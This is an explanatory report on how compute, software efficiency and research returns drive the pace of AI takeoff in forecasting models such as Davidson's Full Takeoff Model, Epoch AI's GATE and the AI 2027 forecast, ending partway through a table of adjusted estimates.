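# How compute and data growth set the pace of AI takeoff in forecasting models

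## Milestones, inputs and effective compute

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating the programming behind new AI systems to far surpassing people at almost every cognitive task. Forecasters disagree about whether it would take months or decades. Several have built models whose equations calculate dates from quantities such as a company's stock of chips and its number of researchers. Those dates depend heavily on how fast a few inputs grow, above all computing power ("compute").

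Forecasters don't agree on where takeoff starts and ends, so a "three-year takeoff" can mean different things in different forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation from the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, takeoff runs from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, ends it earlier, at AI that beats top human experts. Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model for Open Philanthropy in 2023, measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

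### The milestones

The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes it as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The model uses a more exact definition, under which an AI is an AC if a present-day AI company could work as fast with the AI and no human programmers as it would with its programmers and no AI. Running the AI must take no more than 5% of the company's compute.

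The group's April 2025 forecasts used a stronger milestone, the Superhuman Coder (SC). An SC had to match a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, each working 30 times faster and copied 30 times over, whereas an AC only has to replace the coding staff. Forecasts for the two milestones are therefore not interchangeable, although they often appear together.

AI research requires coding, but it also requires research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for AI models' skill at designing and interpreting experiments, measures taste by speed, so a researcher with twice the taste of an expert baseline reaches the baseline's score in half the time on the same hardware. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has an AC's coding ability, and its taste is as good as that of a research staff in which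 everyone is as skilled as the top researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe an SAR as an AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends this beyond AI research, matching or beating the leading human specialists in almost any kind of mental work. To qualify, an AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all these jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI compute.

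Artificial superintelligence (ASI) could take over the same jobs and do them much better. Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. The AI Futures Project measures these leads in standard deviations, so if the best human in a field is four standard deviations above the median, an ASI is twelve above the median. Nobody has observed performance at that level, and the group calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough, so the later milestones are vaguer than AC and SAR.

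In November 2026, all the forecasters in the *Q3.5* update expected SAR to arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much.

### What goes into AI progress

A company uses compute for AI progress in several ways. Training compute is the computation that produces a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, for instance by training small models with and without some change. Inference compute runs finished models, including the AI workers once AI does research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only the compute that runs AI workers, and warns that the results therefore don't show whether a shortage of training or experiment compute could stall progress.

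All of these uses compete for the same chips, and so do paying customers. In Gan's scenario, half of a company's compute goes to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates a proposed disclosure rule with a company that uses 64% of its compute for research on stronger models and 19% for customers. Both splits are hypothetical. Chip supply matters so much in these models because slower growth in supply tends to slow training, experiments and AI workers together, unless the company protects one use at the expense of another.

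Raw chip counts can also be a poor guide to how many AI workers a company can run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Another input is research labour, which companies would get mostly from chips if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that under those conditions one leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers.

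The last input, data, consists of text from the internet, demonstrations by experts, and tasks on which a model can practise and get feedback. Forecasting models cover data in little detail. Davidson's model has no data input, and the AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

### Growth rates

Forecasters state the growth of these inputs as a yearly multiple, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. A quantity that multiplies by *g* every year grows by log₁₀ *g* OOMs per year and doubles every 12 × log 2 / log *g* months.

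Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | OOMs per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
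| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | Software efficiency, in Davidson's 2023 report |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter |
| 4× | 6 months | 0.60 | A company's compute, in Gan's scenario |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | Training compute of frontier language models |

The differences between the rows compound quickly. Three years at 5× a year is a 125-fold increase, while three years at 2.5× is a little under 16-fold. Orders of magnitude are convenient because they turn this multiplication into addition, so a steady growth rate adds the same number of them each year.

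### Software efficiency and effective compute

More training compute makes models more capable, but so do better methods. To put both on one scale, forecasters use software efficiency (*S*): how much capability a unit of training compute buys, relative to some base year. Davidson's illustration is that one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute (*C*) gives effective compute (*E*):

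*E = S × C*

If a company triples its training compute and better methods triple its software efficiency, its effective compute rises ninefold. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on nine times the original compute. In orders of magnitude, each tripling adds about 0.48, for a total of about 0.95. Growth rates also add, so the growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of software efficiency plus that of training compute.

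Outside forecasters can estimate chip supplies and training budgets from things they can count, but they have to infer software efficiency from how much compute different models needed to reach the same capability. This requires a measure of capability, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out. The update now displays its results on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points.

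Estimates of software progress are imprecise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a fivefold yearly efficiency gain when it uses the LLaMA family as its reference, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10. With LLaMA 2, the gain is fourfold and the interval runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 10. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing some usual assumptions can change an estimate by close to a factor of ten, and that much apparent algorithmic progress may really come from better data. If so, *S* already includes gains from data.

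Multiplying compute by software efficiency is also an approximation, because some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. The software efficiency of such a technique depends on the amount of compute, so part of the gain attributed to software would not have appeared without the larger run. Davidson thinks the effect on forecasts is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress, but asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

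### Distance and speed

With a single scale of capability, each milestone becomes a point on it. The time between two milestones is then the distance between the points divided by the average speed of travel:

*years between milestones = distance in OOMs of effective compute / average OOMs per year*

Davidson's 2023 report gives a best guess of 4 OOMs of effective compute for the distance from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. Leaving aside any help from AI in the research, Davidson estimated that effective compute would at first grow by 0.7 OOMs a year, then slow to about 0.4 once developers could no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that goes into the largest training run. At the average rate of roughly 0.5 OOMs a year, takeoff lasts eight years. Faster growth in inputs would shorten it, and if the early rate of 0.7 had lasted, takeoff would have taken less than six years.

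A change in the inputs can affect the date of a milestone, the gap between two milestones, or both. Suppose, for illustration, that AC is 2 OOMs ahead of today's models and SAR is 1 OOM beyond AC.

| Assumption | AC arrives | SAR arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM per year throughout | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
| 0.5 OOMs per year throughout | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| Speed halves once AC arrives | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
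| AC turns out to lie 3 OOMs ahead, SAR still 1 beyond it | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year |

Slow growth from the outset delays both milestones and widens the gap between them. A mistake about how far away AC is shifts every later date but doesn't change the gap. So we can't tell from a one-year delay in the AC forecast alone whether takeoff has become slower.

In practice, the speed of research would not stay constant like this, because the AI itself speeds up the research. In Gan's scenario for the stretch from AC to TED-AI, compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the 18 months that the stretch takes at full speed. If quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, as in Gan's illustration, that growth alone makes research about 2.8 times as fast by the end. Gan also assumes that a TED-AI does research ten times as fast as an AC on the same compute. Together,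 these make the final pace about 28 times the starting pace, and most of the progress comes in the last months.

Milestone dates and the gaps between them can also be linked in ways the simple division leaves out. In the AI Futures Model, early arrival of AC tends to go with a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, is not sure this is correct, because if AC arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

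### The feedback loop

Better AI does more of the research, which improves the software and makes the AI better still. Following one idea through this loop shows where compute matters.

Suppose an AI worker thinks of a change to the way a company trains its models and writes the code for it. This work takes inference compute, and testing whether the change helps takes experiment compute. If it does help, software efficiency goes up, but the AI worker does not become more capable until the company trains or updates a model with the new method. That takes training compute and time. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added this retraining step to the AI Futures Model in August 2026, and takeoff in the model became somewhat slower.

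Tadepalli distinguishes two ways the improved model then strengthens the research effort. It can do research tasks that earlier models couldn't, and it gets more done per unit of compute on the tasks they could. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking the other. Most growth models of research combine research labour into a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and the objection is fair against any model that treats a million mediocre AI workers as equal to a few brilliant ones.

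Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find, which these models describe with the same law of software progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

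A software intelligence explosion is progress that accelerates through this loop with no added chips. AI could also speed up chip design and manufacture, but each cycle of that loop takes years because it involves factories. The AI Futures Model leaves out this hardware loop, although its forecasters shorten their takeoff estimates somewhat to allow for it. Gan has compute grow at a preset rate, and Tadepalli holds it fixed. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes AI's contribution to hardware research and its effect on the wider economy, which in turn affects the money available for training.

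## Earlier models of the distance between milestones

Three models published between 2023 and 2025 estimate the distance between milestones and how quickly AI will cross it. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE simulate AI progress in a growing economy up to full automation. The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* covers the period from automated coding to superintelligence. The three models treat compute very differently, which explains much of why their results differ.

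### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's endpoint is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could adapt their work to the AI within a year and would profit from doing so. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. The starting point is AI that can readily do 20% of these tasks, which could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

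The distance between these points, called the effective compute gap, is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report bases its best guess of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) on weak, conflicting evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about 5 OOMs. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so by an extreme extrapolation, a brain ten times as large would gain about 120. If a model ten times as large needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is only 2 OOMs. But this comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, since an AI could be very good at a fifth of all tasks and still be far from managing the rest. Davidson considered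 anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

To get the speed, Davidson split training compute into the money spent on the largest training run and the computation each dollar buys. Adding software progress gives the growth rate (*g*) of effective compute:

*g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(spending)*

Spending on the largest run depends in turn on the world's spending on computation and the share that goes into that run. Davidson expected investment to jump once the world "woke up" to AI's economic potential, which the model places at the point where AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The report's estimates for the period after that, before any help from AI, convert as follows:

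| What grows | Doubling time | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3 years at first | 0.10 |
| World spending on computation | 3 years | 0.10 |
| Total, with the largest run's share constant | | 0.34 |

Davidson rounded the total to about 0.4. In the report, hardware progress speeds up as research spending accumulates. The largest training run's share of the world's chips can also rise, much faster than anything in the table, but only until it reaches a ceiling.

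If the gap is 4 OOMs and developers can raise that share tenfold, the increase covers 1 OOM quickly. The other 3 OOMs, at 0.4 a year, take seven and a half years, which explains the eight-year takeoff in Davidson's simple calculation. If the gap is only 2 OOMs, the same tenfold increase covers half of it and the rest takes two and a half years, so halving the gap cuts the time by two-thirds. If developers have already raised the share to its ceiling before takeoff begins, a gap of 4 OOMs takes ten years.

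The full simulation adds bottlenecks that this calculation leaves out. It gives a takeoff of about 12 years with human effort alone, and five years when AI does a growing part of the work.

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in research. The human researchers can move to the other half and spend twice as long on each task, so if the AIs keep pace, total output doubles. There will soon be far more AI workers than there were people, which raises output further, though the tasks that still need humans limit the gain. In Davidson's model, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, under the best-guess setting for these bottlenecks, by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64, so most of the acceleration comes late in the crossing between milestones.

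The same logic applies to software research, hardware research and the wider economy, so automation raises every term in the growth equation. Hardware research lets each dollar buy more computation, and economic growth increases the dollars available. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different settings. The median takeoff was just under three years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median is shorter than the five-year best guess partly because Davidson discarded settings that implied AI would already be automating a noticeable part of the economy. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. Some runs also made AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up research considerably by the time it could do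 20% of tasks elsewhere.

The compute needed to train AGI affected takeoff speed more than any other setting. Davidson's median was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to about 10³¹ moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034 and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years. The gap between milestones can't be larger than the distance from existing models to AGI, so a lower requirement tends to shrink the gap. Takeoff also starts while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, which leaves developers more room to increase that share.

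If the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a wider gap between milestones makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because AI becomes useful earlier and has more time to help with the research.

### GATE

Davidson admitted that the model did not explain well why people invest in AI, and that it simply assumed spending would grow faster after the wake-up. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates investment within the model.

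The user supplies assumptions about how hard AI research is, how much effective compute is needed for automation, and how well AI work can replace human work. A simulated planner then divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software to maximize the total value of consumption over time. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and gives the planner more to invest. The model projects how compute, automation, and economic growth change over time.

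*GATE* represents compute in more detail than Davidson's model does. In *GATE*, buying chips gets disproportionately expensive if the world tries to expand supply quickly, because semiconductor production has bottlenecks. Chips also wear out, and both hardware and software approach physical or engineering limits. The technical paper on *GATE* also distinguishes better software, which improves the whole existing stock of chips, from better hardware, which improves only the chips bought afterwards. If chip purchases slowed, gains from hardware research would therefore take longer to reach AI developers, but software gains would spread as before.

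*GATE* also allows developers to make up for a smaller training run by letting the model think for longer. If *C* is the training compute, and a task can use up to *ι* times the usual inference compute, the model counts as if it had been trained on

*C × ι^(1/m)*

where *m* is usually between 1 and 2. With a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, 100 times the inference compute and *m* = 2, AI can do the tasks that would otherwise take a run of 10³¹. So 2 OOMs of extra inference replace 1 OOM of training, at a cost that recurs every time someone uses the AI. The substitution works only over a few OOMs.

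According to the AI Futures Project, GATE puts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. It's hard to know how much weight to give that date. When Epoch AI announced the model, it said the default settings immediately send 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, and called this unrealistic. The planner in the basic version knows in advance how well the investment will pay off, which real investors don't. An optional setting adds uncertainty and can reduce the early spending. Epoch AI's documentation describes all the outputs as conditional on the chosen assumptions, not as the organisation's own forecasts.

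Omitting economic feedback is nevertheless a real weakness of many other models. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, notes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that neither its model nor the AI Futures Model includes this feedback. In GATE, its effect is large well before full automation. Epoch AI found that economic growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, although growth above 30% required automating roughly 50–70%. How quickly that growth could turn into more chips depends on the costs of expanding supply.

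*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the takeoff section of the *AI 2027* forecasts, objects to GATE's treatment of software research. In GATE, research effort comes from money the planner allocates to it, so better software does not directly produce more AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this makes takeoff too slow. They also consider GATE's default ceiling on software efficiency far too low, at 10,000 times the present level compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model. Both models' developers focused on the run-up to full automation and did not claim to predict well what happens afterwards, the period that matters most for the *AI 2027* forecast.

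### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a Superhuman Coder (SC) would arrive in March 2027 and asked how long it would then take to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI). They added a milestone between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and ASI, called the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). The gap between an SAR and an SIAR is twice the gap between a company's median researcher and its best one.

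For each gap, they first estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help and without any more compute. They then estimated how much AI would speed up software progress at each end of the gap, and let the speed-up grow exponentially between those values. If the human-only time is *H* and the speed-up rises from *a* to *b*, the calendar time is

*(H / a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)*

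Going from SAR to SIAR, for example, would take humans alone 19 years, and the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold over that stage. The work would take about nine months at a constant 25-fold speed-up, but it takes three and a half months because the speed-up grows.

| Gap | Human-only time: median (80% interval) | Speed-up | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5× to 25× | 0.3 years |
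| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25× to 250× | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250× to 2,000× | 0.16 years |

Their overall median was about a year, with ASI in April 2028. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch thought the first two gaps would be longer, with about half a year for the first and a year for the second.

Much of this rests on judgement, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. The 19 years come from an estimate that the field would have done about 10 years' worth of research by the time AI matched a median company researcher, and would need 5 more to reach SAR, a 1.5-fold increase in the total. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so the total must grow by a further factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more. If the step to SAR took 10 years rather than 5, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19.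 The speed-ups are no more certain. One method, which multiplied together all the ways an SAR might help, gave a 417-fold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and settled on 25, which agreed with two estimates based on small surveys.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* starts its objection with the sum of the human-only medians, well over a century of work that the speed-ups compress into about a year. Amdahl's Law, a rule from computing, describes how much faster a whole job gets when only parts of it speed up. If researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI can't accelerate, such as collecting data from people, the whole process seemingly can't go more than ten times as fast.

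Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if the research still consists of the same tasks. An AI that chose much better experiments could make the same progress with fewer of them, even if each one took as long to set up and run as before. The arithmetic seems right, but the forecast then depends heavily on AI's research taste rising far above the best human's, and there is little evidence for how much this would help. Eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median estimate was 6.25 times.

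### Why fixed compute makes the results extreme

Kokotajlo and Lifland held compute fixed to isolate the software loop, where improvements take effect much sooner than new chips do. Leaving out compute growth affects the results considerably, and they listed it among the forecast's limitations.

With no new chips, progress depends entirely on whether better AI improves software faster than the improvements get harder to find. According to the AI Futures Project, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research in the *AI 2027* model took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take 13 months. If each doubling instead took 1.2 times as long as the one before, ten would take almost nine years. The ratio is uncertain, and modest changes in it greatly change the forecast, which is a large part of why the 80%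 interval for ASI ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

Compute growth shortens the slow case. If more chips alone were enough to produce a doubling every year, no doubling could take longer than a year. In the example, the last three doublings would otherwise take 14, 17 and 21 months. The forecasters' later model includes compute growth and gives less probability to both the fast and slow extremes. The fast extreme is less likely mainly because the model uses a more cautious estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. In that model, AI also helps less before coding is fully automated, which is one reason its forecasts for coding were later than those of *AI 2027*.

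### How the assumptions about inputs turned out

The models' AGI dates remain untested, but there is now good evidence about how fast their inputs have grown. The AI Futures Project reports that the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040 under Davidson's chosen settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With updated inputs, the model's median date for AGI is in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

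Epoch AI's later measurements show the size of the error in Davidson's growth rates. If FLOP per dollar and world spending both double every three years, the computation that the world buys grows about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of about 2.5-fold a year in AI chip sales and fivefold in frontier training compute. Training compute alone has grown as fast as Davidson expected *effective* compute, which includes software progress, to grow at its initial peak.

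Davidson also assumed that software efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years, and called this conservative because most measurements in particular fields found doubling times of one to two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a much faster gain of fivefold per year, though this estimate is very uncertain.

If training compute and software efficiency each grow fivefold a year, together they add 1.4 OOMs a year. Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs would then take a little under three years to cross without any help from AI, compared with eight years in the original calculation. If software efficiency only doubles each year, the crossing would take four years. These estimates assume that present growth rates hold until the gap is crossed. The rates probably can't last indefinitely, because training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips.

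Davidson's model also got the timing of investment wrong. It placed the wake-up in investment around 2034, which the writer Scott Alexander already thought was much too late when he reviewed the model on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. He also doubted that a single wake-up date made sense, because investors were becoming interested gradually.

### Anchoring to the human brain

Forecasting when growth in inputs will lead to AGI requires an estimate of how much effective compute AGI needs. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both based this estimate on comparisons with the human brain, following Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median forecast of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution.

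The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about sudden AI takeoff, argued against this approach on the grounds that someone might discover a kind of AI that works much better than deep learning. Estimates of how much compute deep learning needs would then be irrelevant. Alexander also suspected that forecasters with many uncertain settings tend to adjust them until the date looks reasonable. They have a lot of room to do this because the plausible range for the compute requirement spans many orders of magnitude.

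One reply is that the method has a better record than one might expect. The AI Futures Project points to Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who around 2000 used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Those predictions look much better now than they did for most of the time since. But the record is short and mixed. Hans Moravec, another pioneer of the method, predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. Another reply is that the general shape of Davidson's result doesn't depend much on the anchor. Alexander could easily move the date of AGI by changing the model's settings, but found it harder to avoid a sharp acceleration in progress near full automation.

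Forecasters have since looked for anchors based more directly on AI. Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the compute requirement by extrapolating a scaling law, which relates a model's training compute to its performance. The AI Futures Project originally estimated the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Each new AI model provides another data point, but forecasters still have to guess how long a time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers.

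## How research effort turns into software progress

After estimating how far away a milestone is, forecasters need to estimate how fast AI will get there, and much of that speed comes from better software. Most recent takeoff models calculate software progress with a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how new ideas drive economic growth. Under this law, progress depends on how much research people are doing and how much they have already discovered.

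### The growth law

With *S* for software efficiency and *R* for research effort, the law is

*dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R*

The left-hand side is the rate at which software efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate, or the proportional improvement per year:

*growth rate of S = R / S^β*

The difficulty exponent β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant research effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the percentage growth once software is twice as efficient. One reason to expect a positive β is that researchers can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli's examples from AI are removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

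Research labour has diminishing returns too, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The law accounts for this with another exponent, λ. Research effort is *R = L^λ*, where *L* is the amount of research labour. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by only about 1.5.

### Why steady progress needs growing inputs

Since the growth rate is *R / S^β*, it stays constant only if *R* grows as fast as *S^β*. In this steady state,

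*growth rate of S = (growth rate of R) / β = (λ/β) × (growth rate of L)*

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour.

If labour stops growing, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time at roughly 4.5 months. If β is 1 and the next doubling also takes 4.5 months, ten doublings would take almost 400 years with constant effort. According to the law, AI companies have kept up their pace only by putting more and more into research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses rough figures in which software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which makes *r* about 1.

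A slowdown in inputs takes time to have its full effect on software growth. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and growth in research labour suddenly drops from threefold to 1.7-fold a year. Software growth eventually falls to 1.7-fold a year, but it is still about 2.1-fold after one year and 1.8-fold after three.

### When AI supplies the labour

The research group Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses an example to show how software progress could slow down or speed up when AI does the research. In its example, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times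 as many, the second doubling takes a month and a half, and each later one is shorter still. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

In Jones's law, the equivalent step is to make labour proportional to compute times software efficiency, *C × S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI workers. Research effort becomes *(C × S)^λ*, and the law turns into

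*dS/dt = C^λ × S^(1+λ−β)*

*growth rate of S = C^λ × S^(λ−β)*

With fixed compute, the growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. Each doubling of software then doubles the labour, and each doubling of labour produces more than one further doubling of software. This acceleration on fixed compute is the software intelligence explosion. The growth rate falls if *r* is below 1 and stays constant if *r* is exactly 1.

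Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, go as follows:

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 2.4 months | 34 months |
| 0 | the same | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 8.4 months | 63 months |

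Over ten doublings, the slowest case takes less than twice as long as the fastest, so the threshold matters less than the word "explosion" suggests. Over 20 doublings, the fastest case takes 50 months and the slowest takes 188.

*r* determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. Halving both exponents leaves *r* at 1.2, but each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the last.

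Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, the power of *S* in the combined equation, rather than for the returns to research. Acceleration requires a value above 1 on both measures, but the numbers are not interchangeable. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns to research are 2, while Ord's *r* is 1.3.

An *r* below 1 doesn't rule out rapid progress. Automating research could greatly increase labour at the start, before the feedback loop has any effect. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes roughly 30 times as efficient within a year.

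Growing compute can also sustain a loop that would otherwise keep slowing down. When *r* is below 1 and compute grows steadily, software's yearly growth in orders of magnitude settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) times that of compute. At *r* = 0.5 the two grow equally fast, and at *r* = 0.8 software grows by four orders of magnitude for every one that compute adds. Slower growth in chip supply would therefore slow software growth too, and by a larger amount the closer *r* is to 1.

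### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort behind it has grown. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for five kinds of software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates for areas of AI, using the number of published papers as a measure of research input.

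| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not significantly below 1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | Erdil and colleagues |
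| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |

Eth and Davidson relied mainly on the earlier computer vision estimate to conclude that *r* is probably above 1. The chess estimate, which comes from the best data, is the lowest. Language models are the most relevant field, and the whole interval for their estimate lies above 1, but that result depends heavily on how one measures research input. Ho and Whitfill also measured input using OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead of papers. Inputs measured this way grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew threefold, which puts *r* just under 1, half the estimate from papers.

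Experiment compute was growing throughout these periods. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding it fixed could push all their estimates below 1. However, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports different results from two versions of its model.

To show how fast progress could become, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates across three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles research effort, whereas λ is normally set below 1 on the assumption that parallel work is partly wasted. With the same *r* and a λ of 0.6, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

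Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for the differences between past research and an automated future in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from computer vision and adjusted the estimate step by step:

| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
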